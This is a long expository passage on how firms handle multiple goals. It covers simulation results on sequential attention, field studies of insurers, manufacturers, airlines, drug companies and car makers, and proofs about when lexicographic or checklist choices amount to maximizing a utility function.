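A firm that pursues its goals one at a time performs worse for a while after each switch. By period 63, the firm with four goals has arranged its decisions to suit the first one. When it turns to the second, it starts undoing that work, and its overall score drops sharply before recovering. With eight goals, 32 periods on each are too few for much progress, and the researchers conclude that a complex organization shouldn't change its goals too quickly.

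Some of the other results matter more for Cyert and March's firm, whose goals tend to conflict. In the main experiments, the goals were nearly unrelated, with small accidental correlations in both directions. When the researchers separated the cases, a single permanent goal worked best where goals happened to support each other. Where goals conflicted, it hurt performance, and taking goals in turn did better. Taking goals in turn also compared better as departments became more dependent on one another, because close links weakened the other two methods. Sequential attention therefore does relatively well in the conditions that Cyert and March had in mind. But if two goals were exact opposites, so that every gain on one was an equal loss on the other, the average would stay at 0.5 under any rule.

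The general pattern of findings also held under many changes to the set-up. The researchers varied the number of decisions from 16 to 60 and the number of departments from two to eight, and raised the number of goals to 16. They let managers change a quarter of all decisions at once every 25 periods, to test whether small steps were causing the standstill.

The timetable resembles sequential attention less than the name suggests. In Cyert and March's theory, a firm turns to a goal because it has missed it, and Radner and Rothschild's manager turns to whichever activity is doing worst. The simulated firm drops a goal when its allotted time ends, whatever the results. Ethiraj and Levinthal give the example of Komatsu, the Japanese maker of earth-moving equipment. Its president, Ryoichi Kawai, had the company pursue quality in the early 1960s, lower costs from 1965 to 1970, and then expansion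 abroad. These phases look planned, but in the late 1970s Komatsu went back to cutting costs in response to a worldwide slowdown.

### Whether the standstill applies to acceptable levels

Ethiraj and Levinthal's rule for accepting a change is much stricter than Simon's satisficing, although they state that the two correspond. Simon's decision maker requires each goal to stay above a minimum, while the managers in their model refuse any decline in a goal, even when it is far above its minimum.

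Suppose a firm wants at least $8 million in profit and $100 million in sales, and currently has $12 million and $95 million. A proposed plan would bring in $11 million in profit and $110 million in sales. Under an acceptable-level rule, the firm would adopt the plan because it meets both levels. The managers in the simulation reject it because profit would fall by $1 million. In effect, they treat the firm's current results as the minimum for every goal.

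How a satisficing firm behaves therefore depends on the margin by which its results exceed its aspiration levels. If it is comfortably above its levels on every goal but one, it can accept almost any change that helps the goal it has missed, much like a manager with a single goal. If it has no margin on any goal, it is in the same position as the managers who reject everything. The margin shrinks when aspiration levels quickly catch up with good results. Cyert and March's firm mostly avoids the standstill simply because nobody checks the other goals when it adopts a remedy.

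### A manager who can weigh goals

Ethiraj and Levinthal stress that their result depends on assuming that each decision affects several goals and that managers cannot trade one goal against another. They write that if managers could reduce all the effects of a change to a single number, the problem would be trivial and many of the results would disappear.

For a simple organization, one can calculate how much better such a manager would do. He adopts any change that raises the average over all goals, even if it causes losses on some of them. The middle row of the table covers all three one-goal methods because they lead to the same average in a simple organization.

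| Managers' rule | Two goals | Four goals | Eight goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a change only if it improves every goal | 0.583 | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Judge each change by one goal | 0.583 | 0.542 | 0.521 |
| Weigh all goals equally | 0.617 | 0.582 | 0.558 |

With eight goals, the manager who weighs them all improves on the starting score of 0.5 by nearly three times as much as the manager who looks at one. A defender of Jensen could fairly say this supports him, because the manager who weighs the goals (bottom row) is maximizing a single objective, as Jensen recommended. The simulation shows that people who can't do this are better off with less information, but not that they are better off than people who can.

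The comparison favours the weighing manager in one respect, because the score is the average that he maximizes. Ethiraj and Levinthal explain that they average the goals only to report results, and that their managers never do. But a coalition has no reason to care about the average, and the three one-goal methods affect its members very differently. If a simple organization with four goals pursues one of them throughout, it ends with about 0.667 on that goal and 0.5 on the other three. If it gives each department a goal, it ends with about 0.542 on all four. If it takes the goals in turn, each reaches about 0.667 during its turn and then falls back to 0.5. The average is the same in all three cases, but if every member of the coalition would leave when its goal stayed below 0.53 for long, only the division among departments would keep everyone.

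Whether managers can weigh goals is partly a question of psychology. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite research showing that people keep separate mental budgets for food, clothes and entertainment, and have trouble adding up gains and losses across them even though all are measured in money. If people have trouble combining sums of money, they will presumably find it harder to combine customer satisfaction with the cost of steel. Ethiraj and Levinthal also cite Robyn Dawes's 1979 finding that simple weighted formulas are often more accurate than experts' judgments. That finding supports their claim about unaided managers, but it also suggests that a firm can help its managers by putting a formula in a spreadsheet.

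Someone still has to choose the weights on the goals. This needn't be difficult in Ethiraj and Levinthal's firm, because they assume that goals can interfere with each other even when everyone wants the same thing. Top managers could choose weights and correct them with experience. In Cyert and March's coalition, the production manager would want a high weight on steady output and the sales manager a high weight on quick delivery. Each could work out from the spreadsheet how much a change in the weights would benefit his own department, so they would have to argue about how much of one goal to give up for another, which the firm had so far avoided deciding.

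## What field studies of firms have found

Simulations show that a firm can do reasonably well by attending to its goals one at a time, but they don't show whether real firms do this. To find out, researchers usually pick two goals, assume that managers care more about one, and look at how firms respond when they fall short on the other. If managers take goals in order of importance, firms should act on a shortfall in the less important goal only when they have met the more important one.

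One can write the firm's action on the lower goal as

action = b·S + c·S·M,

where S is the shortfall on the lower goal, and M is 1 if the firm has met the higher goal and 0 if it has missed it. The response to each unit of shortfall is then b when the firm has missed the higher goal and b + c when it has met it. Different ways of handling goals imply different values.

| How the firm handles its goals | Response when it has met the higher goal | Response when it has missed the higher goal | Sign of c |
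|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of importance | Yes | None | Positive |
| Each department pursues its own goal | Yes | The same | Zero |
| Survival first, and the lower goal matters for survival | Yes | Stronger | Negative |
| Cause and effect, with the lower goal as a means to the higher | Weak | Stronger | Negative |
| Fixed rate of exchange between goals | None | None | Zero |

In the last row, nothing special happens when sales fall just below an aspiration level, because a firm with a fixed rate doesn't use aspiration levels.

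### Insurers that grow once profit is satisfactory

Greve (2008), in *A behavioral theory of firm growth*, tested the fixed order on general insurance companies. He proposed that managers compare their company's size with that of similar companies and want to reach a certain level. Companies below that level grew more than others, especially when they were also meeting their performance goals, so c is positive in the notation above. But they may still have grown somewhat more when performance was poor, which a strict order would not allow.

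This is the most direct field evidence for sequential attention, but there is a more ordinary explanation. Growth costs money, and an insurer needs capital behind the policies it sells, so even managers who thought about size every day would find it easier to expand after a profitable year. Ruling this out would require comparing companies that had the same money available but different profit goals, so that one had met its goal and the other had missed it.

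Eling, Jia and Schaper also studied insurers, for which growth, profit and safety often conflict. They found that companies that put profitability before growth at the start were more likely to end up with both. This suggests that profit first is a sensible order for an insurer, but it doesn't show whether managers follow that order. A company that starts out with better products might also make money early and grow later without anyone choosing an order.

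### Spanish manufacturers with two shortfalls

Mazzelli and her co-authors looked for the cause-and-effect pattern in an annual survey of Spanish manufacturers from 1998 to 2012, covering 2,477 firms and 13,620 firm-years. The higher goal was profitability, measured by return on assets, and the lower one was productivity, the value a firm adds for the labour and capital it uses. March and Simon had described productivity as a means to profit in 1958, so managers with disappointing profits would be expected to look harder at the factory. For both goals, the researchers used the previous year's result as the aspiration level.

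To measure how firms responded to trouble, the researchers estimated how widely firms' production assets (machinery and other tangible assets) varied around the amount predicted for firms of their kind. A wider spread means that firms are departing from their usual pattern, by investing either more or less. The researchers used this measure because average investment barely moves if some firms in trouble build new plants while others postpone all spending.

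As expected, an extra standard deviation of profit shortfall increased the variance of production assets, by about 12 percent among small firms and 16 percent among large ones. Productivity shortfalls also increased this variance, but their estimated effect fell by more than half when the model also included profit, from 0.12 to 0.05 for small firms and from 0.18 to 0.07 for large ones.

The more interesting estimates are for firms whose productivity and profit had both fallen. The percentages below are calculated from the reported coefficients and standard deviations.

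| Effect of an extra standard deviation of productivity shortfall on the variance of production assets | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Profitability has held up or risen | +10% | +21% |
| Profitability has fallen too | +2% | −6% |

Under the cause-and-effect rule, the numbers in the second row should be larger, but they are much smaller. Firms seem to follow a fixed order, responding to poor productivity when profit is satisfactory and hardly at all when it isn't. The researchers draw much the same conclusion, and suggest that headquarters becomes less willing to let production managers choose their own projects when profits are down. The rule did better when productivity had risen. Falling profit then made investment more varied, as predicted, so the researchers call their support mixed.

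The measure makes these results hard to interpret. If every firm with two shortfalls closed its oldest production line, the spread of investment would not increase, even though every manager was thinking about the factory. The researchers suggest a similar explanation for a related result. A profit shortfall increased the spread of investment much less when productivity was also down, perhaps because managers had all identified production as the problem. Spending on technical training also became more uniform when productivity moved away from its level, which the researchers attribute to training being part of regular budgets.

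There are other reasons for caution. The claim that profit ranks above productivity depends partly on a comparison of the two shortfall effects, which the researchers describe as statistically significant although the p-values they report are above 0.05. When they measured aspirations against other firms instead of the previous year, one of the two interaction effects disappeared among large firms. They had no data on how the firms were organized, so they couldn't check whether headquarters took decisions away from the factory. The study period also includes the Spanish recession that began in 2008, when a firm might have postponed a project because it couldn't borrow the money.

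### Airlines after an accident

Gaba and Greve's airline study found the opposite sign. *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety*, INSEAD Knowledge's summary for managers, describes how they combined fleet and accident records for airlines around the world. They counted only accidents that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly, and looked at whether the airline sold aircraft afterwards. An airline that replaces its fleet usually sells the old aircraft at a discount and pays a premium for the new ones.

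Among airlines with better-than-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55 percent after such an accident, and those with high profits by 29 percent. If airlines always put profit ahead of safety, the low-profit ones should have reacted less. Spare money cannot explain the difference, because the airlines with less of it reacted more. The figures fit Gaba and Greve's argument that low profits make safety a matter of survival.

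Among airlines with poor safety records, low-profit airlines were 50 percent more likely to sell aircraft than high-profit ones. This comparison is less helpful because struggling airlines have other reasons to sell, such as needing cash. The 55 and 29 percent figures avoid most of this problem because each describes a change after an accident rather than a difference between groups.

Bad publicity had a similar but smaller effect. Less profitable airlines were more inclined to sell when press coverage of their aircraft was at its worst. After two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 Max, INSEAD Knowledge predicted that few airlines would cancel their orders, since the main customers were profitable budget carriers. This would have been a good test, but the 2020 pandemic disrupted airlines' orders for different reasons.

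An airline can pay more attention to safety without becoming safer. The same article cites existing evidence that safety records get worse when profits are low, and suggests that senior managers may replace aircraft partly to make up for cost-cutting elsewhere. If so, top managers are attending to safety while the people who schedule maintenance are attending to costs, and one airline can show both patterns in the same year.

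According to Dawn's *Less safety conscious firms* (2015), Peter Madsen examined all large commercial airlines in the United States from 1990 to 2007 and found most accidents among those close to their profit targets. BYU, his university, said in a news release that the risk of accidents fell as airlines moved further from their financial goals in either direction.

A fixed order and a survival rule could together produce this shape, though neither does so alone. Managers of an airline far above its profit target have room to think about safety, and those far below it may fear that one crash would finish the airline. When the target is within reach, a manager may give it all his attention. Madsen suggests, according to Dawn, that attention to safety may slip near the target without anyone noticing. The explanation fits, but someone who had seen only half of the curve would have confidently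 drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Accidents at large airlines are also rare, so a few of them can change the shape.

Survival probably matters at different times in different firms. In *Variable Risk Preferences in New Firm Growth and Survival*, Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie (2017) proposed that founders shift their attention between staying in business and reaching their aspirations, depending on the firm's age, size and results. In a panel of 14,760 new professional-services firms, they found that attitudes to risk changed as firms got older. Like nearly everyone in this field, they inferred attention from the risks they observed.

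### Drug companies that use one goal to excuse another

In all the rules considered so far, the higher goal affects how the firm treats the lower one. Keil, Syrigos and colleagues (2023), in *(In)Consistent Performance Feedback and the Locus of Search*, found that the lower goal also affects how the firm treats the higher one. They collected 2,370 firm-years of clinical trial data, from 1993 to 2021, on 98 established drug companies that together account for more than 80 percent of the industry's sales.

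The higher goal was the number of drugs that passed late-stage trials, which test whether a drug works. These trials cost far more than earlier ones, and a company that fails at them soon has nothing new to sell. The lower goal was the number that passed early-stage work, which mainly concerns safety. The researchers calculated each aspiration level as a weighted average of competitors' results and the company's own past results, and the data fit best with 90 percent of the weight on competitors.

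They then looked at where companies searched for new drugs. Search was "unfamiliar" if a drug entered trials in a disease area where the company had run no trials for five years, and "external" if the company had licensed or bought the drug from someone else.

| Situation | Drugs in unfamiliar areas | Drugs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Late-stage results below the level (early-stage results ignored) | 0.8 more | 0.3 more |
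| Late-stage below, early-stage also below | 0.8 more | No clear effect |
| Late-stage below, early-stage above | 0.6 fewer | 1.2 fewer |

Each figure is the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation drop in late-stage performance. The average company in the sample started about one unfamiliar drug and about 0.36 external drugs a year. The estimated fall of 1.2 external drugs is more than the average company had to cut, so the direction of this estimate is more reliable than its size.

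Under strict sequential attention, early-stage results should make no difference while the late-stage goal remains unmet, but here they reversed the response. The theory also predicts that a company that has met its late-stage goal will turn to an early-stage shortfall, for instance by putting more drugs into trials. The estimated effect on the total number of drugs entering trials is practically zero. The drug companies therefore seem to have considered the early-stage goal while the late-stage goal was unmet but not after meeting it, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

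Keil and colleagues explain the result by self-enhancement, the wish to keep a good opinion of oneself. A research director whose late-stage trials have failed can point to the early ones that succeeded. Looking for a solution inside the company then supports his favorable view of his work, because it implies that the company's own scientists can solve the problem, while buying a drug from a rival implies that they can't.

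Vanity isn't the only possible explanation for this behaviour, because a company whose laboratories have just produced several promising drugs has less need to look elsewhere. The researchers partly addressed this by controlling for the number of drugs at each stage. The effect remained, although the estimate for external drugs fell from −0.37 to −0.14. But a count of drugs doesn't show how promising they are, and the researchers didn't ask the directors about their reasoning.

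Other research also suggests that firms respond to several goals together. Hu describes a 2005 study by Baum and colleagues that looked at two goals in one industry and found that missing either one was enough to lead firms to take risks. If firms attended to the goals in a fixed order, missing the lower goal would not be enough by itself.

### Three goals for a car

A manager with three goals who has dealt with one must choose which of the other two to turn to next. Hu's dissertation examines this choice using data on the fuel efficiency, safety and reliability of cars sold in the United States from 1980 to 2009. One of her methods, panel vector autoregression, relates each goal's result in one year to earlier results on all three goals. If cars that become safer in one year tend to become more reliable in the next, but the reverse does not happen, attention may be moving from safety to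 reliability.

Her main result was that no simple rule described the order in which firms attended to their goals. Shifts of attention depended on the context and on how closely the goals were correlated, and she concluded that the theory needed substantial modification. She also questioned earlier studies' assumption that every firm in an industry follows the same rule. In Cyert and March's theory, the order depends on who is powerful in each firm, so there is no reason to expect firms to share a rule.

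Car data are hard to interpret because cars take years to develop, so an improvement in this year's model may reflect a decision from several years ago. Governments also regulate fuel use and safety, so a car maker may improve both because the law changed rather than because it had finished working on reliability.

Hu quotes Seigo Kuzumaki, a Toyota manager who spoke to *Automotive News* in 2010 about the company's safety recall. Toyota was moving engineers to safety work, at the risk of slowing down new products, and Kuzumaki called this "the right compromise at the right time." It is hard to tell, even from his own account, whether he weighed one goal against the other, as "compromise" suggests, or took them in turn, as "the right time" suggests.

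For-profit social enterprises, which try to make money while serving a social purpose, offer better evidence that firms differ in their priorities. Stevens, Moray and colleagues (2015), in *Attention allocation to multiple goals*, studied 148 of them. The relative attention they gave to social goals depended on how far their values concerned other people, how businesslike their identity was, and what resources they had. The effect of resources is relevant to organizational slack, since a firm with money to spare has less need to choose between goals. But relative attention doesn't show whether a firm pursued its goals at the same time or in turn. A firm that gave social goals 40 percent of its attention might have divided its attention that way every week, or attended only to social goals for about five months of the year.

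### Why a maximizing firm can look the same

Even if all these studies had found that firms always dealt with a lower goal only after meeting the higher one, this would not show that the firms lacked a utility function. A firm that constantly weighs all its goals will still appear to take them in turn if it cares a great deal about falling short of a goal and very little about exceeding it.

Take an insurer with levels for profit and size, and let p and s be its results minus those levels, each in points. It maximizes

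U = 10·min(p, 0) + max(p, 0) + 4·min(s, 0) + ½·max(s, 0).

Each point of profit below the level subtracts 10, and each point above it adds 1. Each point of size below the level subtracts 4, and each point above it adds ½. Each year the insurer can put its effort into raising either profit or size by one point.

| Profit | Size | Gain from a point of profit | Gain from a point of size | Works on |
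|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Missed | 10 | 4 | Profit |
| Missed | Met | 10 | ½ | Profit |
| Met | Missed | 1 | 4 | Size |
| Met | Met | 1 | ½ | Profit |

A researcher who studied this insurer would find that it responds to a shortfall in size only when it has met its profit goal. Sequential attention predicts this pattern, with b equal to zero and c positive, yet the insurer uses the same formula every year to compare the goals. The formula doesn't need sharp corners at the aspiration levels, because a smooth curve that flattens quickly would produce nearly the same choices.

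Gaba and Greve's figures of 55 and 29 percent are also what one would expect from an airline whose only goal was survival, with safety and profit as ways of reaching it. Such an airline would replace aircraft after a crash if the crash threatened its existence, and would worry less if it were rich.

Statistical methods that average over many firms also obscure sequential attention to goals. Suppose half the insurers in a sample put profit strictly first and the other half put size strictly first. When profit is poor, only the second half responds to a shortfall in size, but when profit is good, all of them do. The average response is therefore half as strong in bad years as in good ones, and the sample looks like a single kind of firm that always gives size partial attention. Annual data can obscure the sequence within a single firm. If its managers work on profit until June and on size from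 July, the annual accounts show progress on both.

### Data that could tell them apart

The easiest difference to observe is whether a firm responds when the same effort would achieve more of one goal than before. Suppose the insurer has missed both goals by a wide margin when a rival collapses, leaving thousands of customers looking for a new company. The effort that would raise profit by one point can now raise size by three. The maximizing insurer goes after the customers because it values the gain in size at 12 and the gain in profit at 10, while an insurer that takes goals in a fixed order keeps working on profit.

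This test can refute a strict order, but it can't fully refute maximization. If the insurer ignores the customers, a defender of maximization can always say that it gives a point of missing profit a weight of 100 instead of 10, because each refusal only shows that the rate is higher than the terms it refused. Still, a researcher could ask managers whether they would give up thirty points of size for one point of profit, and at some stage it becomes easier to believe that they weren't thinking about size.

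Evidence on side effects would be more informative. The insurer's managers might, for example, have two equally profitable proposals before them. One raises premiums and loses some customers, while the other negotiates lower prices with repair garages and loses none. A utility maximizer that values size at all would choose the second. In Cyert and March's account, managers would adopt whichever proposal they examined first and discuss any lost customers at a later meeting. This comparison requires both proposals to be available already, because a maximizer that had to spend time or money finding each proposal might also stop at the first good one.

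Published accounts don't record the proposals that a firm rejected or the order in which managers heard them, but minutes of meetings and internal planning papers sometimes do. A researcher with ten years of minutes from one company could see which result opened each discussion, what the managers proposed, and whether anyone mentioned the effect on other goals. The minutes would cover only one company, but they would be more direct evidence of whether managers attend to goals sequentially than several thousand firm-years of investment figures.

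A third kind of evidence is a costly reversal. The two-plan factory pays to change its plan and pays again to change back, while its customers, costs and choices remain the same. A factory that gave each plan a fixed score would not make both changes. In real companies, though, a great deal usually changes between a decision and its reversal, including the aspiration levels.

### Changing structure on purpose

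Some companies reverse themselves repeatedly, and the management scholars Jackson Nickerson and Todd Zenger have argued that they may be right to. In 2002 they proposed a theory of why a firm might move back and forth between a centralized and a decentralized structure. A firm has only a few distinct formal structures to choose from, but the way people work (whom they call, whose opinion they respect) changes slowly. For a while after a reorganization, the firm combines the new structure with many of the old habits and gets some of the benefits of both. When the old habits fade, the firm loses this advantage and has reason to change back.

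As an illustration, suppose the independence that divisions really exercise is scored from 0 to 1. A centralized structure moves the score towards 0 and a decentralized one moves it towards 1, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each year. A firm that keeps one structure ends up near 0 or 1. If it changes structure every two years, the score eventually swings between about 0.39 and 0.61. If it changes every five years, the swing widens to between about 0.25 and 0.75. A firm that wants a score near the middle can therefore stay closer to it by alternating structures than by keeping either one.

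The factory gains nothing of this kind, because each plan takes full effect within the quarter. Variation in its output is moderate when averaged over the year, but not in any single quarter. How much carries over from one phase to the next determines whether alternation produces a mixture or only a series of opposite mistakes.

In 2012, Peter Boumgarden, Nickerson and Zenger published case studies of Hewlett-Packard and the newspaper *USA Today*. They compared alternation with ambidexterity, in which a firm tries to develop new products and exploit its existing ones at the same time, usually in separate units. They argued that alternation can contribute importantly to long-run performance. Two well-known companies can illustrate how alternation works, but they can't show how often it succeeds, because a firm bankrupted by its reorganizations would be less likely to be chosen for study.

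These cases concern structures, so they are only indirect evidence about goals. In Cyert and March's firm, nobody considers both goals at once, whereas Nickerson and Zenger's manager considers both throughout and alternates between structures because no single structure provides the mixture he wants. That manager could easily have a utility function. Reversals are therefore evidence against maximization only where little carries over between phases, as in the factory. It would also help to know whether the Hewlett-Packard executives who ordered each reorganization expected somebody to undo it later or believed that this time they had found the right structure.

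## Whether a firm with fixed targets has a utility function

The two-plan factory switches back and forth between plans because its managers turn to whichever goal they have just missed. They could instead fix their target levels and the order of their goals once, and judge every available plan by them at each choice. Whether such a firm has a utility function depends on seemingly minor details of its procedure, such as whether it treats a delivery one day late the same as one ten days late.

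### What a utility function requires

A utility function gives every option a number, and a firm that maximizes one chooses an available option with the highest number. Its choices must therefore come from a ranking that is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for every pair of options, it places one above the other or treats them as equally good, and it is transitive if C is at least as good as A whenever C is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A.

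With a finite number of options, these two conditions are enough for a utility function to exist, because one can score each option by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. If the firm ranks C above B and B above A, then C scores 3, B scores 2 and A scores 1.

No scores can exist if a firm picks only B from one set of plans and only C from another, when both plans are in both sets. B would have to score both higher and lower than C.

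When a firm has infinitely many options, a complete and transitive ranking of them does not guarantee a utility function, a point some textbooks have overlooked. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticizes the finance scholars Fama and Miller for asserting that such a ranking always has one. There must also be a list of reference options, which may be endless. Whenever the firm prefers one option to another, some option on the list must lie between them in the ranking or tie with one of them. A firm that cares only about profit meets this condition, because there is a fraction between any two different profits and one can list all the fractions (1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on).

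### Pass-or-fail tests in a fixed order

The simplest firm with fixed targets applies one test per goal, starting with the most important. Its managers first test all the available plans. If any plans reach the required level, the managers discard the rest, and if none does, they keep them all. They then apply the next test to the remaining plans, and continue until they have applied every test.

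Suppose there are n tests, and let sᵢ be 1 if a plan passes test i and 0 if it fails. Give each plan the score

u = 2^(n−1)·s₁ + 2^(n−2)·s₂ + … + 1·sₙ.

For the factory that puts delivery first, passing the delivery test is worth 2 and passing the variation test is worth 1. Plan A has steady output and slow delivery, plan B has uneven output and fast delivery, and plan C uses a warehouse to pass both tests.

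| Plan | Delivery (worth 2) | Variation in output (worth 1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fail | Pass | 1 |
| B | Pass | Fail | 2 |
| C | Pass | Pass | 3 |

The powers of two work because each test is worth one more than all the later tests put together. With five tests, the first is worth 16 and the other four total 15, so a plan that fails the first test can't make up for it later, which is how the managers treat it. Whenever they discard a plan, some plan they keep has a higher score, and the plans left at the end have passed the same tests and so have the same score.

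The factory therefore has a utility function, although nobody there has compared a day of delivery time with a point of variation. It chooses plan C when it can afford the stock and plan B when it can't. In a long run of bad quarters, it would stay on plan B and pay for no changes. If it put steady output first, A would score 2 and B would score 1, so it would stay on plan A. Having several goals and judging each by a minimum level therefore doesn't by itself make a firm cycle between plans.

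Any weights that make the first test worth more than the second, such as 100 and 1, would lead to the same choices. The scores therefore don't show that delivery matters twice as much as steady output.

Economists call this procedure choice by checklist. Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *A million answers to twenty questions*, showed that it is "nearly equivalent" to maximizing utility. Their example is a customer at a used-car lot who asks for cars below a maximum price, then for those with a manual transmission, then for sports cars, then for Italian ones, and drives away in a red Alfa Romeo.

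Their proof that such a customer has a utility function also covers checklists that never end, as long as the customer needs only finitely many steps for any particular choice. It treats passes and failures as the digits of a binary fraction. An option that passes the first and fourth tests and fails all the others gets ½ + 1/16 = 0.5625. (A few fractions have two binary forms, so two different records could get the same number. Giving test i a value of 1/3ⁱ instead of 1/2ⁱ avoids this.)

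The proof in the other direction builds a checklist from a utility function. For each fraction r, the checklist has a test that an option passes if its utility is at least r. The best available option survives every step, because whenever any remaining option passes a test, the best one passes too. Any worse option eventually fails a test that the best one passes. The equivalence is only "nearly" complete because this argument requires restricting the sets from which the agent chooses, for example to finite sets. Mandler and colleagues show that without such a restriction, a checklist can still come as close as one likes to the utility maximizer's choices.

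They present this as an answer to Simon's objection that maximization may place an unbearable burden of calculation on the decision maker. A checklist of k tests can distinguish 2ᵏ grades of option, so twenty tests can distinguish more than a million. Cyert and March's five goals for price and output would give 32 grades.

But the shortest checklists can contain strange tests. Three tests can sort eight options ranked from 8 (the best) down to 1: whether the option is one of 5, 6, 7 and 8; whether it is one of 3, 4, 7 and 8; and whether it is one of 2, 4, 6 and 8. No manager would recognize the last test as a goal. Mandler and colleagues note that the shortest checklist may not be the easiest to use. Somebody who already knew the ranking could design these tests, but a firm's tests come from bargaining between departments, and the firm gets whatever ranking those tests imply. The theorem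 suggests that consistency takes little effort, which is a real point against Simon, but a consistent ranking may still be one that nobody in the firm would have chosen.

### Goals that matter by degree

A pass-or-fail firm that can't deliver within 10 days treats 11 days the same as 40. Most managers would want to get as close to 10 days as possible. The Filipino economist José Encarnación described a firm whose managers do this in his 1964 article "Constraints and the Firm's Utility Function". According to Moldau's *A Theory of the Firm Allowing for Multiple Objectives* (2002), a goal in Encarnación's model stops determining the firm's choice only when the firm has completely satisfied it.

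Let gᵢ be a plan's result on goal i and kᵢ the target for that goal. Under this rule, the firm first compares plans by min(g₁, k₁), so a result above the target counts as no better than the target itself. If two plans tie, it compares them by min(g₂, k₂), and so on. Results on the last goal have no upper limit. This order is called lexicographic because dictionaries sort words in the same way.

Suppose a firm choosing among the four plans in the earlier table of profit and sales has a profit target of $8 million, and sales is its last goal. Plans A, B and C all count as $8 million in profit, and D, with a profit of $5 million, drops out. Plan C has the highest sales of the remaining three, at $115 million, so the firm chooses C. If the only alternatives were D and a plan with $6 million in profit and $20 million in sales, the firm would choose the second plan, giving up $140 million in sales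 for $1 million in profit.

When at least one plan meets the required levels for all goals before the last, the rule amounts to maximizing the last goal subject to those minimum levels. The best-known example is William Baumol's model from the late 1950s, in which a firm maximizes revenue once its profit is sufficient. Moldau credits Rosenberg (1971) with observing that such models are cases of lexicographic preference. In *Jose Encarnación*, a memorial to their colleague, Fabella and de Dios (2001) apply the idea to poorly paid university teachers, who do the minimum of teaching and research and maximize their outside earnings.

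A firm has a utility function if at least one of its available plans always meets its profit target. The function scores each plan that meets the target by its sales and every other plan at −1. Since sales can't be negative, the firm always chooses the plan with the highest score.

When profit is below its target, any difference in profit outweighs any difference in sales. The economist Gérard Debreu is the usual source for the proof that no utility function can represent such an ordering if both quantities can vary continuously.

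1. For each profit figure between $7 million and $8 million, take two plans, one with sales of $100 million and one with sales of $101 million. The plan with higher sales must have the higher score, so there is a gap between the two scores.
2. Every gap between two numbers contains a fraction. Pick one for each profit figure.
3. If one profit figure is higher than another, both of its plans must score above both plans at the lower figure. Its gap lies entirely above the other gap, so the two fractions are different.
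4. Every profit figure between $7 million and $8 million therefore has a fraction of its own. But one can list all the fractions, and no list can contain every number between 7 and 8. So there can't be such a score.

The ranking in this proof is complete and transitive, so the firm's choices are consistent, but the scores it needs cannot all fit in order on the number line. The firm can instead describe its position with two numbers, capped profit and sales. Encarnacion (1981), in *The Lexicographic Consumer Theory*, used such a "vector-valued" utility to recover some familiar results of consumer theory.

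This also explains why a checklist can't reproduce the order. To determine profit exactly, the firm would have to finish an endless series of tests, one for each possible cut-off, before it could consider sales.

In practice, accountants don't report profit to infinitely many decimal places. If they report profit and sales in whole dollars, and sales never reach $1 billion, the score

1,000,000,000 × min(profit, 8,000,000) + sales

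reproduces every choice. Debreu's proof therefore tells us little about whether a real firm with such priorities could be consistent. The score is more informative, since it shows how extreme the priorities are. One dollar of missing profit outweighs any possible difference in sales.

Moldau instead objects that each goal in Encarnación's sequence keeps its place until the firm has fully satisfied it. In Moldau's own model, a goal's importance depends on how well the firm is doing on it, so another goal can overtake it before then, and two can be equally pressing. He also distinguishes goals that a firm can convert into one another from goals that it can't. If managers have a rate for converting revenue into profit, he argues, they have a single objective with two parts, and only goals without such a rate should be called multiple objectives.

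By this standard, Williamson's later models of managers are not quite utility models. In a 1967 version, managers maximize a function of staff, slack and discretionary investment, subject to reporting a minimum profit. Moldau points out that this function can't represent their whole ranking of plans, because profit takes priority whenever it is below the minimum. When the minimum is within reach, though, one can repair the function like Baumol's, by giving a very low score to any plan that misses the minimum.

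Priorities of this sort would affect how firms respond to prices. Ryder (1973) notes that a strict order rules out substitution, so a buyer who is still short of the first good doesn't switch to the second when it gets cheaper. Any increase in the budget goes to one good at a time. He thought that ordinary economic analysis of the market for teachers could mislead if school administrators had such priorities. An administrator who put teachers first, and had enough of them, would spend any increase entirely on other things, so teachers would make up a shrinking share of the budget despite their priority.

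But Moldau's more flexible order produces the usual smooth substitution in most cases. He concludes that the same pattern of demand can fit either an ordinary utility function or an order of goals that have no common scale. So economists have had little reason to give up the simpler theory, and Fabella and de Dios report that Encarnación's idea had a lukewarm reception for most of his career.

### Taking the first acceptable plan

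So far the firm has looked at every available plan before choosing. Under an acceptable-level rule, it stops at the first plan that passes. In the table of four plans, a firm with minimum levels for both profit and sales went through the plans alphabetically and adopted B, even though C had higher profit and sales. No weighted sum of profit and sales could explain that choice, but a different kind of score can.

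| Plan | Acceptable? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | 4 |
| C | Yes | 3 |
| D | No | 2 |
| A | No | 1 |

The acceptable plans rank first, in the order the firm looks at them. The unacceptable ones follow in reverse order. This assumes that a firm settles for the last plan it looked at if it finds none acceptable. The firm then chooses the plan with the highest score from any available subset of the four. The same construction works for any number of plans if the firm always looks at them in the same order.

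This meets the formal definition of a utility function, but it is a peculiar one. B scores higher than C only because it comes earlier in the alphabet. If somebody had swapped the labels on the two folders, the firm would have adopted the better plan. An economist who inferred the firm's goals from its choices would conclude that it disliked profit and sales.

The construction fails if the order depends on which plans are available. Suppose the managers consider two proposals in alphabetical order, but three or more in order of sales, with the highest first. If only B and C are available, they look at B first and adopt it. If D is also available, they look at D first, reject it because its profit is too low, and then adopt C. The firm chooses B over C in the first case and C over B in the second, although the only difference is the presence of D, which it would never accept.

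No score can predict both choices. The best we can do is score every acceptable plan 1 and the rest 0, as Simon did in 1955. The firm always chooses a plan with the highest available score, so it still maximizes something in the weak sense that allows ties. But this score predicts only that the firm will adopt an acceptable plan, which we already knew.

Mandler and colleagues give a similar example of a customer who looks first at the cameras on a shop's top shelf. Two shops with identical stock may sell her different cameras because they arrange their shelves differently. For such cases they cite the work of Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant, who study choices from ordered lists instead of sets. One could then say that "plan B, presented first" and "plan B, presented third" are different options. This may be the right description, but it makes a utility function much less useful, because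 one can no longer predict a choice from the options alone.

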